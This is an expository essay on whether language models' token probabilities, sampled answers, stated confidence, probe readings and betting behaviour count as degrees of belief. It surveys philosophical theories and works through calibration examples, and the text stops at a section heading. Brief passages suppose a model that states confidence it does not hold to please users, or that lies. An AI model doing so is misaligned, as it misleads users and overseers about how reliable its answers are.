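# Do token probabilities and internal states of language models amount to degrees of belief?

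## What a credence is and what can be measured in a language model

A credence, or degree of belief, is how confident someone is that a claim is true, usually written as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Philosophers, statisticians and economists developed the idea to describe people. Researchers now also apply it to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, which learn from text to predict how a passage continues. At every step, a model computes probabilities for pieces of text, whereas a credence concerns a claim about the world. Researchers have proposed several other measures of a model's confidence, which can give different results. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who ascribe credences to models generally mean it literally. They find it plausible but unproven that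 models have credences, and they doubt that the usual methods would measure them correctly even if models do have them.

### Degrees of belief

A lecturer has a job offer from one university and is waiting to hear from another that she prefers. A friend there tells her that two candidates remain and that she is more likely to get the job. If the friend is only 51% confident, turning down the offer in hand looks reckless, but at 80% it may be sensible. Titelbaum's chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* uses a case like this to show that describing people as believing or disbelieving something, or as more confident in one thing than another, leaves out how much more confident they are, which also matters to action.

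Suppose the friend believes to degree 0.8 that the lecturer will get the job. The number describes how strongly she believes it. Believing that the *chance* is 0.8 is different, because the number is then part of what she believes. She might believe this if the committee were about to draw one of five lots, four of them bearing the lecturer's name. After the committee has voted, she can know that the outcome is no longer a matter of chance and still be 80% confident until she hears the result. Her degree of belief can also differ from what she says. She might say "80%" out of kindness while privately thinking the odds are even.

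The same credence can also reflect different states of knowledge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, a woman who knows nothing about wine has credence 0.5 that an Austrian Schilcher is a white wine, and the same credence that a coin she knows to be fair will land heads. She holds a firm view about the chances only in the case of the coin.

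A credence is held in a proposition, which is the content of a sentence and is either true or false. "Fincher directed Fight Club" and "It was Fincher who directed Fight Club" are two sentences that express the same proposition. This running example comes from Keeling and Street. The film came out long ago, so who directed it is no longer a matter of chance, and any probability below 1 must reflect either somebody's uncertainty or something other than belief.

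It makes sense to attribute credences to a person or a network if its attitudes have enough structure for numbers to describe them well. The numbers don't have to be written inside the head or the network. Titelbaum compares requiring that to refusing to measure the temperature of a gas because its molecules carry no numbers.

### How a model turns text into probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. The network turns each token of its input into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a long series of layers, each of which recomputes every vector in the light of others in the text. The vector at a given layer and token is a hidden state. From the last of these the network computes one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any real numbers, and a function called softmax converts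 them into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the logit of token $k$, $N$ is the vocabulary size, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user sets. The token probability $p_k$ is the probability that the model assigns to token $k$ coming next, given the text so far.

Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of just three tokens, "David", "Quentin" and "Sofia", and the input "Who directed Fight Club?" gives them logits of 3, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. With the same network and logits, the probability of "David" rises to 0.98 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.63 at temperature 2. Keeling and Street take this as a reason for caution about treating such probabilities as credences, since a credence should be a property of the model and the user sets the temperature. They suggest that the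 least arbitrary choice is the temperature used in training, typically 1.

To generate text, a program picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the network again. This is called sampling. If the program picks "David", the next token will very probably be "Fincher". Some versions first limit the choice to the $k$ most likely tokens (top-k) or to the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a threshold $p$ (top-p). Both limits make the output look less varied than it would if the program sampled from the model's full distribution.

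Multiplying token probabilities gives the probability of a whole sequence, its string probability:

$$p(w_1 \dots w_n \mid \text{input}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(w_t \mid \text{input}, w_1 \dots w_{t-1})$$

If "David" has probability 0.84 and "Fincher" after it has probability 0.95, the string "David Fincher" has probability 0.80. Longer strings quickly become improbable. A sentence of fifty tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about 0.000014 even if it is true.

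### What training optimises

A base model is a network trained only to predict text. At each position in the training text, the network outputs a probability distribution over the next token, and the training procedure computes a penalty of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. This penalty is called the log loss, or cross-entropy. It is 0.17 if the network gave that token a probability of 0.84, and about 3.2 if it gave 0.04. The procedure repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to lower the penalty. If tokens follow a given passage with frequencies $q_k$, and the network gives them probabilities $p_k$, the average penalty $-\sum_k q_k \ln p_k$ is smallest when every $p_k$ equals $q_k$, so the ideal base model reproduces the frequencies of text.

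Truth matters to the task of imitating text only so far as the text is truthful. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model which always produced "I don't know" would make no factual errors but would still fail at this task, because its output would match the language very poorly. Wagner and Abend (2026) make a similar point in *Express Your Doubts* with a biased coin. A model's completions of a sentence about the toss will follow how people write about coins, which need not match how often this coin lands heads.

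Base models continue text and often don't answer questions, so developers train them further to produce the post-trained models that most people use. They start with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the next-token loss but applies it to instructions paired with good responses (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). They then commonly tune the model on human preferences between pairs of answers. Increasingly, they also add reinforcement learning on tasks where a program checks the outcome, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the expected one (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). This reward-based training scores the model's outputs and turns the model into a policy, a distribution over actions shaped by what earns reward as well as by what is frequent in text.

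### Five numbers for one claim

At least five measurable quantities are candidates for a model's degree of confidence that Fincher directed Fight Club. Each is a confidence signal. The figures below are illustrations unless a source is named.

**The token probability of "Yes".** The experimenter gives the model the input "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?", runs the network once and reads off the probability of "Yes" as the next token. No sampling is necessary. Many studies use "True" and "False" instead and divide by their sum, as Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, do:

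$$\hat c = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

Some researchers pool the probabilities of tokens that mean the same thing, such as "Yes", "yes" and "absolutely". A rule for deriving a credence from such probabilities is called a bridge principle, and different rules can give different credences. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) groups tokens into a "True" class and a "False" class, then sets its certainty score to the maximum, 1, whenever the two most likely tokens fall in the same class. If "True" has a probability of 0.35, "true" 0.33 and "False" 0.32, the score is 1, even though the pooled probability of truth is only 0.68.

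**Sampling agreement** is the share of a model's answers that mean the same thing when an experimenter asks it the same open question many times. If $m$ of $k$ answers to "Who directed Fight Club?" name Fincher, the agreement is $m/k$. In an example from Keeling and Street, 95 of 100 answers name Fincher, which would suggest a confidence of about 0.95. They contrast this with a split of 40 for Fincher, 25 for Tarantino and 35 for Coppola.

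Sampling methods need a way to decide which answers mean the same. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use a second language model to reduce each response to a short canonical answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together. They thereby estimate the sum of the string probabilities of all responses that share a meaning. They sample at temperature 1, whereas Matta and colleagues use 16 samples at temperature 0.5. For a model with two possible one-token answers, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes a 70 to 30 split to about 84 to 16. Matta and colleagues also spell out an assumption that users of the method mostly leave unstated. The variation among answers comes from the random sampling that generates text, and it measures uncertainty about the world only if the model's distribution over answers coincides with its credences.

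**Stated confidence.** The experimenter can ask the model "How confident are you that Fincher directed Fight Club?" and record the number or phrase it gives. Prompts vary widely. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives the model a question and its own earlier answer, then asks for one of ten labels, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0), with no reasoning.

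When a language model states its confidence as a number, that number is sampled text. *ConfTuner* (2025) makes use of this fact. It takes the network's logits for the numbers from 0 to 100 after the text "Confidence:" and applies a softmax to get the probability that the model will state each one. Suppose that "90" has probability 0.6 and "60" has probability 0.4. A single run will produce one or the other at random, and the average over many runs will be about 78, a number the model never states. It is easy to confuse the confidence a model states, such as 90, with the probability that it will state that number, which here is 0.6.

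**A probe's reading.** A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as its input. The experimenter collects many statements whose truth is known, runs each through the model, saves the hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer and token, and fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\hat c = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

comes out high for the true statements and low for the false ones. Then she runs "Fincher directed Fight Club" through the model and reads off, say, 0.91. Other probes learn to predict whether the model's own answer to a question is right. The language model itself never produces any of these numbers. The experimenter has fitted them to her own labels, using information that the hidden states contain.

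A model's stated confidence can differ greatly from what probes detect in its hidden states. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) summarises earlier results by Cacioli on instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Under a minimal prompt, these models gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. On the same items, linear probes separated right answers from wrong ones with scores between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. The hidden states therefore held some information that the stated figures lacked, though a score of 0.6 is not much better than guessing.

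An old way to measure a person's credence is to look at the bets she will take. Suppose we offer her a contract that pays $1 if Fincher directed Fight Club and nothing otherwise, and raise the price until she refuses. If the most she will pay is 85 cents, her credence is 0.85, provided she cares only about the expected payout. More generally, a bet that wins $a$ if the claim is true and loses $b$ if it is false is fair at credence $b/(a+b)$, so risking $17 to win $3 is also fair at 0.85. With a language model, the experimenter describes the contract in the prompt, varies the price and records whether the model accepts. Because the outputs are sampled, the model may shift gradually from accepting to declining as the price rises, and one natural convention is to use the price at which it accepts half the time.

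### Calibration and coherence

Researchers judge confidence signals mostly by calibration. A signal is calibrated on a set of questions if, among the answers to which it gives confidence $x$, a share $x$ are correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = x) = x$$

For a finite test, the usual measure of departure from this is the expected calibration error. The experimenter sorts the $N$ answers into bins by confidence and computes

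$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are correct and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. Say that a model answers 100 questions, 60 of them with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6, and gets 45 of the 60 and 24 of the 40 right. The bin at 0.6 is perfect and the bin at 0.9 is too high by 0.15, so the error is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. Matta and colleagues use a relative of this measure that squares the gaps, averages them and takes the root, which weighs large gaps more heavily and gives about 0.12 here.

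Coherence concerns how credences fit together, regardless of the facts. A set of credences is coherent if it obeys the probability axioms: none is below 0, logical truths get 1, and $cr(p \text{ or } q) = cr(p) + cr(q)$ whenever $p$ and $q$ cannot both be true. So credences in "Fincher directed Fight Club" and its denial must sum to 1, and nobody should be more confident that Fincher directed Fight Club than that he directed a film. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Freedman and Toni (2025) which suggests that models' reported credences break basic axioms. People break them too, and most philosophers who defend the axioms treat them as a standard for rational belief, not a description of human psychology.

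An engineer who wants to flag unreliable answers may need only a calibrated signal, and what it measures inside the model hardly matters. Researchers who want models to be honest about their own uncertainty need more, because a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person, as Stephanie Lin and colleagues observed in 2022. Its figures would then be accurate without reflecting any confidence of its own. Matta and colleagues treat the credence as a hidden quantity that can't be read off the model's weights, and they do not assume that a model has one. For the claim about Fincher, a single model might yield 0.68 from its token probabilities, 0.95 from repeated answers, "90%" when asked, 0.91 from a probe and 0.85 from its bets. Which of these numbers, if any, is the model's degree of belief?

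## Theories of degree of belief and what each requires of a model

Philosophers disagree about what a degree of belief is, even for people, and the answer determines which of these numbers is the model's degree of belief. Some define a degree of belief, or credence, by the choices a person would make. Others take it to be an internal state that explains those choices, and still others think it is an ordinary belief about how probable something is. A language model could meet one of these definitions without meeting the others.

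### Credence as a disposition to bet

Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and Bruno de Finetti, in 1937, tied degrees of belief to betting. In a simple version of their definition, a person's credence of 0.85 in a claim consists only in her willingness to pay up to 85 cents for a contract that pays one dollar if the claim is true. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, cautions that Ramsey and de Finetti may still have thought of credences as mental states, but ones that we should understand through behaviour.

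For a language model to have credences in this sense, some of its outputs must count as taking or refusing bets, and the highest price it will pay for a bet must stay much the same when the experimenter rewords the bet. The model must also value the winnings, which is the hardest condition to meet because the money is usually hypothetical, and a model that outputs "I accept" may have nothing to gain or lose.

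A person with firm credences can still fail the betting test. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, gives the example of someone who refuses to bet on religious grounds. She would pay nothing for any contract, yet she may be very confident that people who bet go to hell. A chatbot trained to decline gambling would likewise fail the test even if it had firm credences. Williamson still allows that betting is a moderately good guide to the credences of fairly rational agents who are willing to bet.

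### Preferences and interpretations

The statistician Leonard Savage started from preferences in general. In his theory, an act is a function from possible states of the world to outcomes. Betting 100 dollars' worth of prize on Fincher, for instance, yields the prize in every state where he directed Fight Club and nothing in the rest. The agent's preferences among acts must satisfy certain axioms. One is transitivity, and another is the sure-thing principle, on which a preference between two acts may depend only on the states where their outcomes differ. Keeling and Street summarise the theorem that Savage proved. If the preferences satisfy the axioms, there is exactly one credence function $cr$, and a utility function $u$ that is fixed apart from its zero point and unit, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. For an act $f$ that yields outcome $o_i$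 in the set of states $E_i$, this is

$$EU(f) = \sum_i cr(E_i)\,u(o_i)$$

Suppose an agent can choose between a prize if Fincher directed Fight Club and the same prize if a ball drawn from an urn of balls numbered 1 to 100 has a number no higher than $k$. She is indifferent when $k$ is 85. The two options then have equal expected utility, and because the prize is the same, the utilities cancel, leaving $cr(\text{Fincher}) = cr(\text{85 or lower})$. If she regards every ball as equally likely, her credence that Fincher directed the film is 0.85. Unlike the price of a contract, this result doesn't depend on how much she values each extra dollar.

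A language model would need preferences of this kind across a vast range of acts. If it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, no utilities would fit, because A would need a higher utility than itself. The theorem would then provide no credence function for the model. If the theory were applied this strictly, many people would also lack credences, since human choices often break the axioms.

Interpretationism is less strict. It holds that a system has the beliefs and desires that best explain its behaviour as a whole, even if a few choices don't fit. The system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to promote them. Its internal workings aren't directly relevant. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, associate the view with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, and David Lewis's work on "radical interpretation"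 belongs to the same family.

This requires a language model to act in ways rich enough to need an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein do not think it matters that most of its actions are text, because a person who lived entirely through text could still have beliefs. They also point to coding agents, which split a task into steps, run tests and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to explain this behavior by beliefs about the code and a desire to meet the user's specification. However, the user sets these agents' goals, and the agents tend to begin each session with no memory of the last.

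Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat. A slight change in a question can lead to very different behaviour, which makes it hard to find one set of beliefs and goals that explains all of it. They suggest that each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or that the model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe.

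Either suggestion would change what the confidence signals measure. If every conversation produces a new agent, asking the same question in 100 conversations means polling 100 agents that started out identical, and 95% agreement among them need not mean that any one of them is 95% confident. If the model aims to please, its stated confidence may reflect what users like to hear more than what it believes.

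### Credence as a state inside the model

Mentalists hold that credences are real psychological states which, together with desires, cause behaviour. According to Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a state inside a network represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the network uses that information. To complete "The keys to the cabinet ...", for example, a model has to track that the subject is plural. If a probe can read "plural" from the hidden states, the information is there. Researchers can then erase it and see whether the model begins to choose the wrong verb form. Lasri and colleagues did this in 2022 and found that the model's grammar got worse, which is good evidence that it had been using the information.

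A representation must also be able to be wrong. Millière and Buckner discuss a frog whose brain state is usually caused by flies and sometimes by bees. If the state represented whatever caused it, it would represent "fly or bee" and could never be wrong. Many philosophers therefore say that a state represents what it has the function of detecting, and that a history of selection, such as evolution or learning, gives it that function.

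Because credence comes in degrees, strengthening a state that is a model's credence in a claim should also make the model more likely to assert the claim, less likely to check it, and more likely to accept worse odds on it.

As Schwarz points out in *Are credences beliefs about probability?*, the scale from 0 to 1 is a convention, and we could measure credences from 0 to 100 or by their logarithms. He is attracted to the view that the numbers measure comparative confidence, which Miriam Bowen defended in 2026. On this view, the basic fact is that someone is more confident of one claim than of another, and if her comparisons satisfy certain constraints, exactly one probability function represents them. Squaring all her credences would leave their order unchanged, but if she is equally confident in a claim and its denial, the squared values would be 0.25 each, which don't sum to 1.

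A probe's 0.91 and a token probability of 0.68 for the same claim could reflect the same underlying confidence on different scales, provided that both rank other claims in the same order. If the rankings differ, no change of scale can reconcile them.

In 2007, Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek declined to define credence in other terms. On their account, as Goodman describes it in *Degrees of confidence are not subjective probabilities*, credence is a theoretical posit that we should accept because of what it explains. A language model would then have credences if the best theory of its behaviour needed them. The account sets no particular test in advance, so it is easy to apply to a new kind of system but gives experimenters little guidance.

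### Credence as belief about probability

Andrew Moon and Elizabeth Jackson proposed in 2020 that credence is a kind of ordinary belief. To have credence 0.5 that a package has arrived is to believe that its arrival has a probability of 0.5 given one's evidence. Lennertz, who defends a view of this kind, takes this probability to be evidential probability, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim. It can't be an objective chance, because the package has either arrived or not, and it can't be one's own credence, because the definition would then be circular. He argues that the view could easily explain why nobody should be 75% confident in both a claim and its denial, because the two beliefs would contradict each other.

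Lennertz also discusses a well-known objection. Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if a certain mathematical statement is true. Her evidence therefore settles whether the package has arrived, so the evidential probability that it has is either 0 or 1, but she can't work out which. She can reasonably be 50% confident without believing that the evidential probability is 50%. A language model asked whether a very large number is prime is in much the same situation. Lennertz replies that Amy *accepts* 50% as a guide to action without believing that it is true.

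Schwarz raises the more basic problem that we can understand a description of someone who bets on a claim and says she is confident of it, while judging that the evidence points the other way. She may be irrational, but the description would make no sense if credence were just belief about evidential probability. Ray Buchanan and Sinan Dogramaci offered a revised version of the view in 2026, in which "the probability is 0.5" is true or false only relative to a body of evidence that can vary with who is assessing it. Schwarz thinks this still ties credence too closely to evidence. He suggests making the statement relative to a probability function instead, but doubts that we can explain what it is to believe such a statement without already using the idea of credence.

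The belief-first view would require a language model to have ordinary beliefs, some of them about probability, and something that counts as its evidence. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, find it unclear what a model's evidence could be when it doesn't perceive the world. Goldstein and Levinstein are more willing to treat a model as updating its beliefs on information in the prompt. That would help identify the model's evidence about a document the user has just supplied, but it would help less with Fight Club, because whatever evidence the model had was in its training text, which it can no longer consult.

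### Doubts about credences in people

Some philosophers doubt that even people have credences. Goodman names Richard Holton and Williamson among those who have questioned whether the notion is legitimate.

Goodman accepts that people have subjective probabilities but denies that the ordinary word "confident" expresses them. Suppose Juan thinks it 90% likely that he weighs at least 75 kilograms, and 90% likely that he weighs at most 77. That leaves a 10% chance that he weighs less than 75 and a 10% chance that he weighs more than 77, so he must think it 80% likely that his weight is between the two. If being confident meant having a probability of at least 85%, Juan would be confident of each limit but not of the range between them. To most of the speakers Goodman consulted, that sounds like a contradiction or a very strange state of mind.

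If Goodman is right, "How confident are you?" and "How likely is it?" can have different correct answers, and a model that had learned ordinary English well might respond to them differently. He notes, however, that the difference disappears when people answer a question and then say how confident they are in their answer. Many experiments on language models use this procedure, so his argument does little to undermine them.

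### What researchers mean, and whether it is true

Keeling and Street give several reasons for taking researchers literally when they attribute confidence to language models. Researchers support such statements with measurements, which suggests that they think there is something to measure. The statements can't just be shorthand for token probabilities, because they concern facts about directors and capital cities as well as which word comes next. Many researchers also say their goal is honest models, so they want more than a useful signal. Keeling and Street allow that some researchers may speak more loosely.

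They also argue that researchers have the mentalist theory in mind. If researchers were following Savage, they would present consistent choices as evidence, but they mostly present stated confidence and the frequencies of answers. Researchers also treat a model's credences as the same kind of state as a person's, though made of different stuff. This is possible if a state counts as a credence because of the role it plays in a system's computations. Treating the two as the same kind of state also means that Holton's doubts, if correct, would apply to models as well as people, and all these attributions of credence would be false.

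A model's own reports are poor evidence that it has credences, since it learned to imitate people who talk about theirs. Keeling and Street think an inference to the best explanation is more promising:

1. Language models have abilities such as finding their way around a simulated environment by text commands and then describing its layout.
2. The best explanation is that they have internal states that are degrees of confidence about the environment.
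3. If the existence of something best explains what we observe, we have reason to believe that it exists.

We would then have reason to believe that language models have credences. Keeling and Street object to the second premise because a model might manage such tasks by using statistical patterns in language that are good enough to predict the next word. This rival explanation needs support too. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring that a system only predicts words because its developers trained it to do so. Using patterns in language may also be how a model represents an environment.

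Probes can tell true statements from false ones, which is some evidence for the premise. But Keeling and Street point out that the states the probes detect might not be beliefs. If a model had desires about claims that happened to be stronger when the claims were true, a probe could pick up those desires. Even if the states are beliefs, they might not come in degrees. Williamson describes Lottie, who has one of 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery. She bets as though her chance of losing is 0.9999, but she carefully avoids believing that she will lose. She has a very high credence without an outright belief, so the two are different states, and finding one in a model would not establish the other.

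Keeling and Street were right to call credences in language models plausible but unproven, given the evidence they had in 2024. To strengthen the case, researchers would have to find a state that varies by degrees and show that changing it changes how much the model relies on a given claim.

### Whether a model's states aim at the truth

Hofweber and colleagues grant that the states inside a language model represent the world, but argue that in a base model they aren't beliefs, because a belief is correct only if it is true. Someone who falsely believes he is the head chef of a French restaurant has a defective belief, but someone who only imagines it has made no mistake. On their account, the states of a base model have a different standard, because training adjusts them to predict text. Truth often helps with prediction, but it matters only as a means to it. If a false but simple picture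 of the world predicted the text better than a true one, the false picture would meet this standard better.

They think further training can change this. When developers reward a model for truthful answers, its states can acquire the function of being true, and so become beliefs. Training on text that developers chose for its truth might have the same effect, though text that was true only by luck wouldn't be enough. Connecting the model to its surroundings through a camera might also work.

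Human raters reward what they believe to be true, which Hofweber and colleagues raise as a difficulty for their own proposal. Suppose all the raters wrongly thought that Quentin Tarantino directed Fight Club. Answers naming Tarantino would earn the reward, and training would strengthen the states that produced them. Tracking the truth and tracking the raters' opinions lead to different answers only where the raters are wrong, and there training favours their opinions.

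Hofweber and colleagues compare this to perception, which may connect us only to how things appear. The comparison is weaker than it looks. A frog may respond to small dark specks, but its ancestors survived by eating flies, and a frog that caught only specks that weren't flies would starve. In training on human feedback, by contrast, an answer gets no reward for being true unless a rater recognises that it is true.

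A better reply appeals to the developers' purpose. Millière and Buckner note that designers' intentions may settle the function of some artificial systems. If developers hire raters to make a model truthful, a rater's error is a fault in the training and doesn't change its aim. Millière and Buckner also report an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that tuning on human preferences can select for factual accuracy. When a program checks the answers, the reward doesn't depend on a rater's opinion. The case that post-trained models have beliefs is therefore stronger for arithmetic than for subjects on which raters are often wrong.

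The argument matters only if belief depends on function. For someone who defines credence by bets or by the best interpretation of behaviour, how a model came to behave as it does is irrelevant.

### The signal each theory favours

In the earlier example, one model gave five different figures for the claim that Fincher directed Fight Club. The theories point to different ones.

| Theory of credence | Signal it favours | Figure |
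|---|---|---|
| Disposition to bet | The price the model will pay | 0.85 |
| Best representation of preferences | The full pattern of its choices, including bets | None from a single bet |
| Best interpretation | All of its behaviour together | None from a single signal |
| Internal state | A probe's reading, if the model uses what the probe detects | 0.91 |
| Belief about probability | Stated confidence, if the model believes what it states | 0.90 |
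| Primitive notion | Whichever signal best explains its behaviour | Open |

Hofweber and colleagues take the pooled token probability of "yes" versus "no" to be the strength of a model's belief. They call this *revealed* belief and accept that this measure would fail for a model that could lie.

Sampling agreement, at 0.95, is harder to justify as a measure of credence on any of these theories. Someone who is 60% confident in Fincher and 40% confident in Tarantino will name Fincher every time if she wants to be right, so her answers agree 100% of the time even though her credence is 0.6. For agreement to measure a model's credence, the model would have to give each answer with a frequency that roughly matches its credence in that answer, and Keeling and Street know of no mechanism that would ensure this.

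## From the probability of a sentence to credence in what it says

A language model gives a probability to every string of tokens, including "Fincher directed Fight Club". This string probability measures how likely those exact words are to come next in a text, which is different from the model's credence that Fincher directed the film. The string probability would be tiny, as it would for almost any true sentence, because most true sentences are never written.

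### Why true sentences are improbable

The probabilities of all the complete strings that could follow a given input add up to 1, so if "Paris is in France" gets a large share, little is left for "Fincher directed Fight Club". Credences are limited in this way only when the claims exclude one another. A person can be 99% sure of both these claims and of a million others.

Length lowers the probability further. The true sentence of fifty tokens, each with probability 0.8, came out at about 0.000014. A false sentence of ten tokens, each with probability 0.5, comes out at about 0.00098, nearly seventy times as high. Researchers often correct for this by averaging the log probability over the tokens, as *Shades of Zero* (2025) does. The fifty-token sentence then scores 0.8 per token. But these averages aren't probabilities. Suppose that after "Who directed Fight Club?" a model gives "David" a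 probability of 0.84 and then "Fincher" 0.95, and gives "Quentin" 0.11 and then "Tarantino" 0.99. The two strings have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.11. Their averaged scores are 0.89 and 0.33, which add up to 1.22 for two answers that can't both be right. The wrong answer's score rises because "Tarantino" is easy to predict after "Quentin".

A claim can also have a much lower string probability than a logically stronger one. Anyone who believes that Fincher directed Fight Club should be at least as confident that somebody did, but hardly anyone writes "Somebody directed Fight Club", because it is too obvious to mention.

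Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give a formula that separates some of these influences. They treat a string $s$ as the result of someone choosing a message $m$ and then putting it into words, either grammatically ($g=1$) or with an error ($g=0$):

$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\,P(g \mid m)\,P(m)$$

$P(m)$ is the probability that someone will express the message, not the probability that it is true. "He went to the store" is more probable than "Cordelia went to the store" because texts mention unnamed men far more often than women called Cordelia. This effect can even outweigh grammar. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gave the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", since people mostly write about one moon.

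Word association can also outweigh sense in determining a sentence's probability. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 base models on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, one describing a possible event and the other an impossible one. In the hardest pairs, the possible event was odd and its key word was unrelated to the topic, while the impossible sentence used a related one. For example, a car gets a parking ticket "by the explorer" (possible) or "by the brake" (impossible). On these pairs, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, and smaller models often did better than larger ones. The result may exaggerate the problem a little, because some of the sentences have a second reading, as when "by the brake" means beside it.

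The models did much better when the possible event was also a typical one, such as a doctor discovering a cure. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) notes that probability of occurrence correlates with plausibility. String probability therefore carries some information about what is true, along with a great deal about length, topic and style.

### Competition between wordings

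Even when a question has one right answer, that answer may have many wordings, and the model has to divide its probability among them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", which is a good answer but not an option, and leave so little for "Whirlpool bath" that "Puddle" gets the highest probability of the four. In another example, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but gives "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada".

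They measured the effect with a question about why a bar closed. GPT-3 gave "it was 3 AM" a log probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. If these are natural logarithms, the second answer is about 55 times less probable, though it is just as good an explanation. They then reversed the sentences and measured the log probability of "the bar closed" after each of the two times, which was about −12 in both cases. The difference vanished because the model was now scoring the same words each time, with the explanation as part of the input.

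Most questions can't be turned round like this, so Holtzman and colleagues propose dividing by how probable an answer $y$ is after a neutral piece of text, such as the word "because" alone:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{question})}{P(y \mid \text{neutral text})}$$

On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, this division raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33% to 58%. The score is useful for choosing among options, but it can't be a credence, because it measures how much the question raises an answer's probability and not how probable the answer is. If the question raises "Whirlpool bath" from 0.00002 to 0.002 and "Bathtub" from 0.01 to 0.3, their scores are 100 and 30, so "Whirlpool bath" scores higher even though it is still improbable. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues,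 2023) adds that the division penalises any answer that is right for many different questions.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also work out when competition cannot affect which answer the model chooses. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for every other string. Even if all of that belonged to other words for a puddle, the total for that answer would be 0.45, still less than 0.55. Competition can change the choice only if the probability outside the listed options is at least as large as the gap between the top two. Even when the choice cannot change, the model's confidence in an answer remains uncertain, since its confidence in "puddle" here could be anything from 0.35 to 0.45.

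The obvious remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the wordings of an answer, which requires knowing which wordings say the same thing. Names make this difficult. In *Probability and Propositions*, Chalmers discusses Wanda Tinasky, the pseudonymous author of some letters to Californian newspapers. Most people now think she was a poet called Tom Hawkins. If they are right, then "Tinasky is Hawkins" says the same as "Tinasky is Tinasky" on one view of propositions, which holds that a belief about a person is the same belief whichever name we use. Chalmers imagines a scholar who has not yet compared the texts and gives credence 0.5 to "Tinasky is Hawkins" but is certain that "Tinasky is Tinasky". Chalmers concludes that this view is wrong about the objects of credence. If he is right, an experimenter who pools a model's answers about Tinasky with its answers about Hawkins may attribute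 to the model confidence in something it has not inferred.

### Three bridge principles

A yes-or-no question avoids most of this competition for the same reason that reversing the bar sentences did. The wording of the claim goes into the input, and the model only has to affirm or deny it. Suppose a model asked "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" divides its probability as follows.

| Reply | Probability |
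|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.55 |
| Other affirmations, such as "Sure" | 0.10 |
| Denials | 0.15 |
| Hedges, such as "Probably" and "Unsure" | 0.12 |
| Anything else | 0.08 |

Keeling and Street examine three bridge principles. The *simple* principle uses only the probability of "Yes", so the credence is 0.55. It ignores "Sure" and "Absolutely", which affirm the claim just as well.

The *additive* principle sums the probabilities of all the affirmations and gives 0.65. However, some of the other 0.35 goes to irrelevant continuations rather than doubt, because language models give some probability to every token, including "triangle" and "Basingstoke". On this principle, a model that was more likely to ramble would be less confident that Fincher directed the film.

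The *normalised* principle leaves out everything except affirmations and denials:

$$cr(X) = \frac{P(\text{affirmations})}{P(\text{affirmations}) + P(\text{denials})} = \frac{0.65}{0.65 + 0.15} = 0.81$$

So whether this model is more than 80% confident depends on which principle the experimenter picks.

### The Minimal Assent Connection

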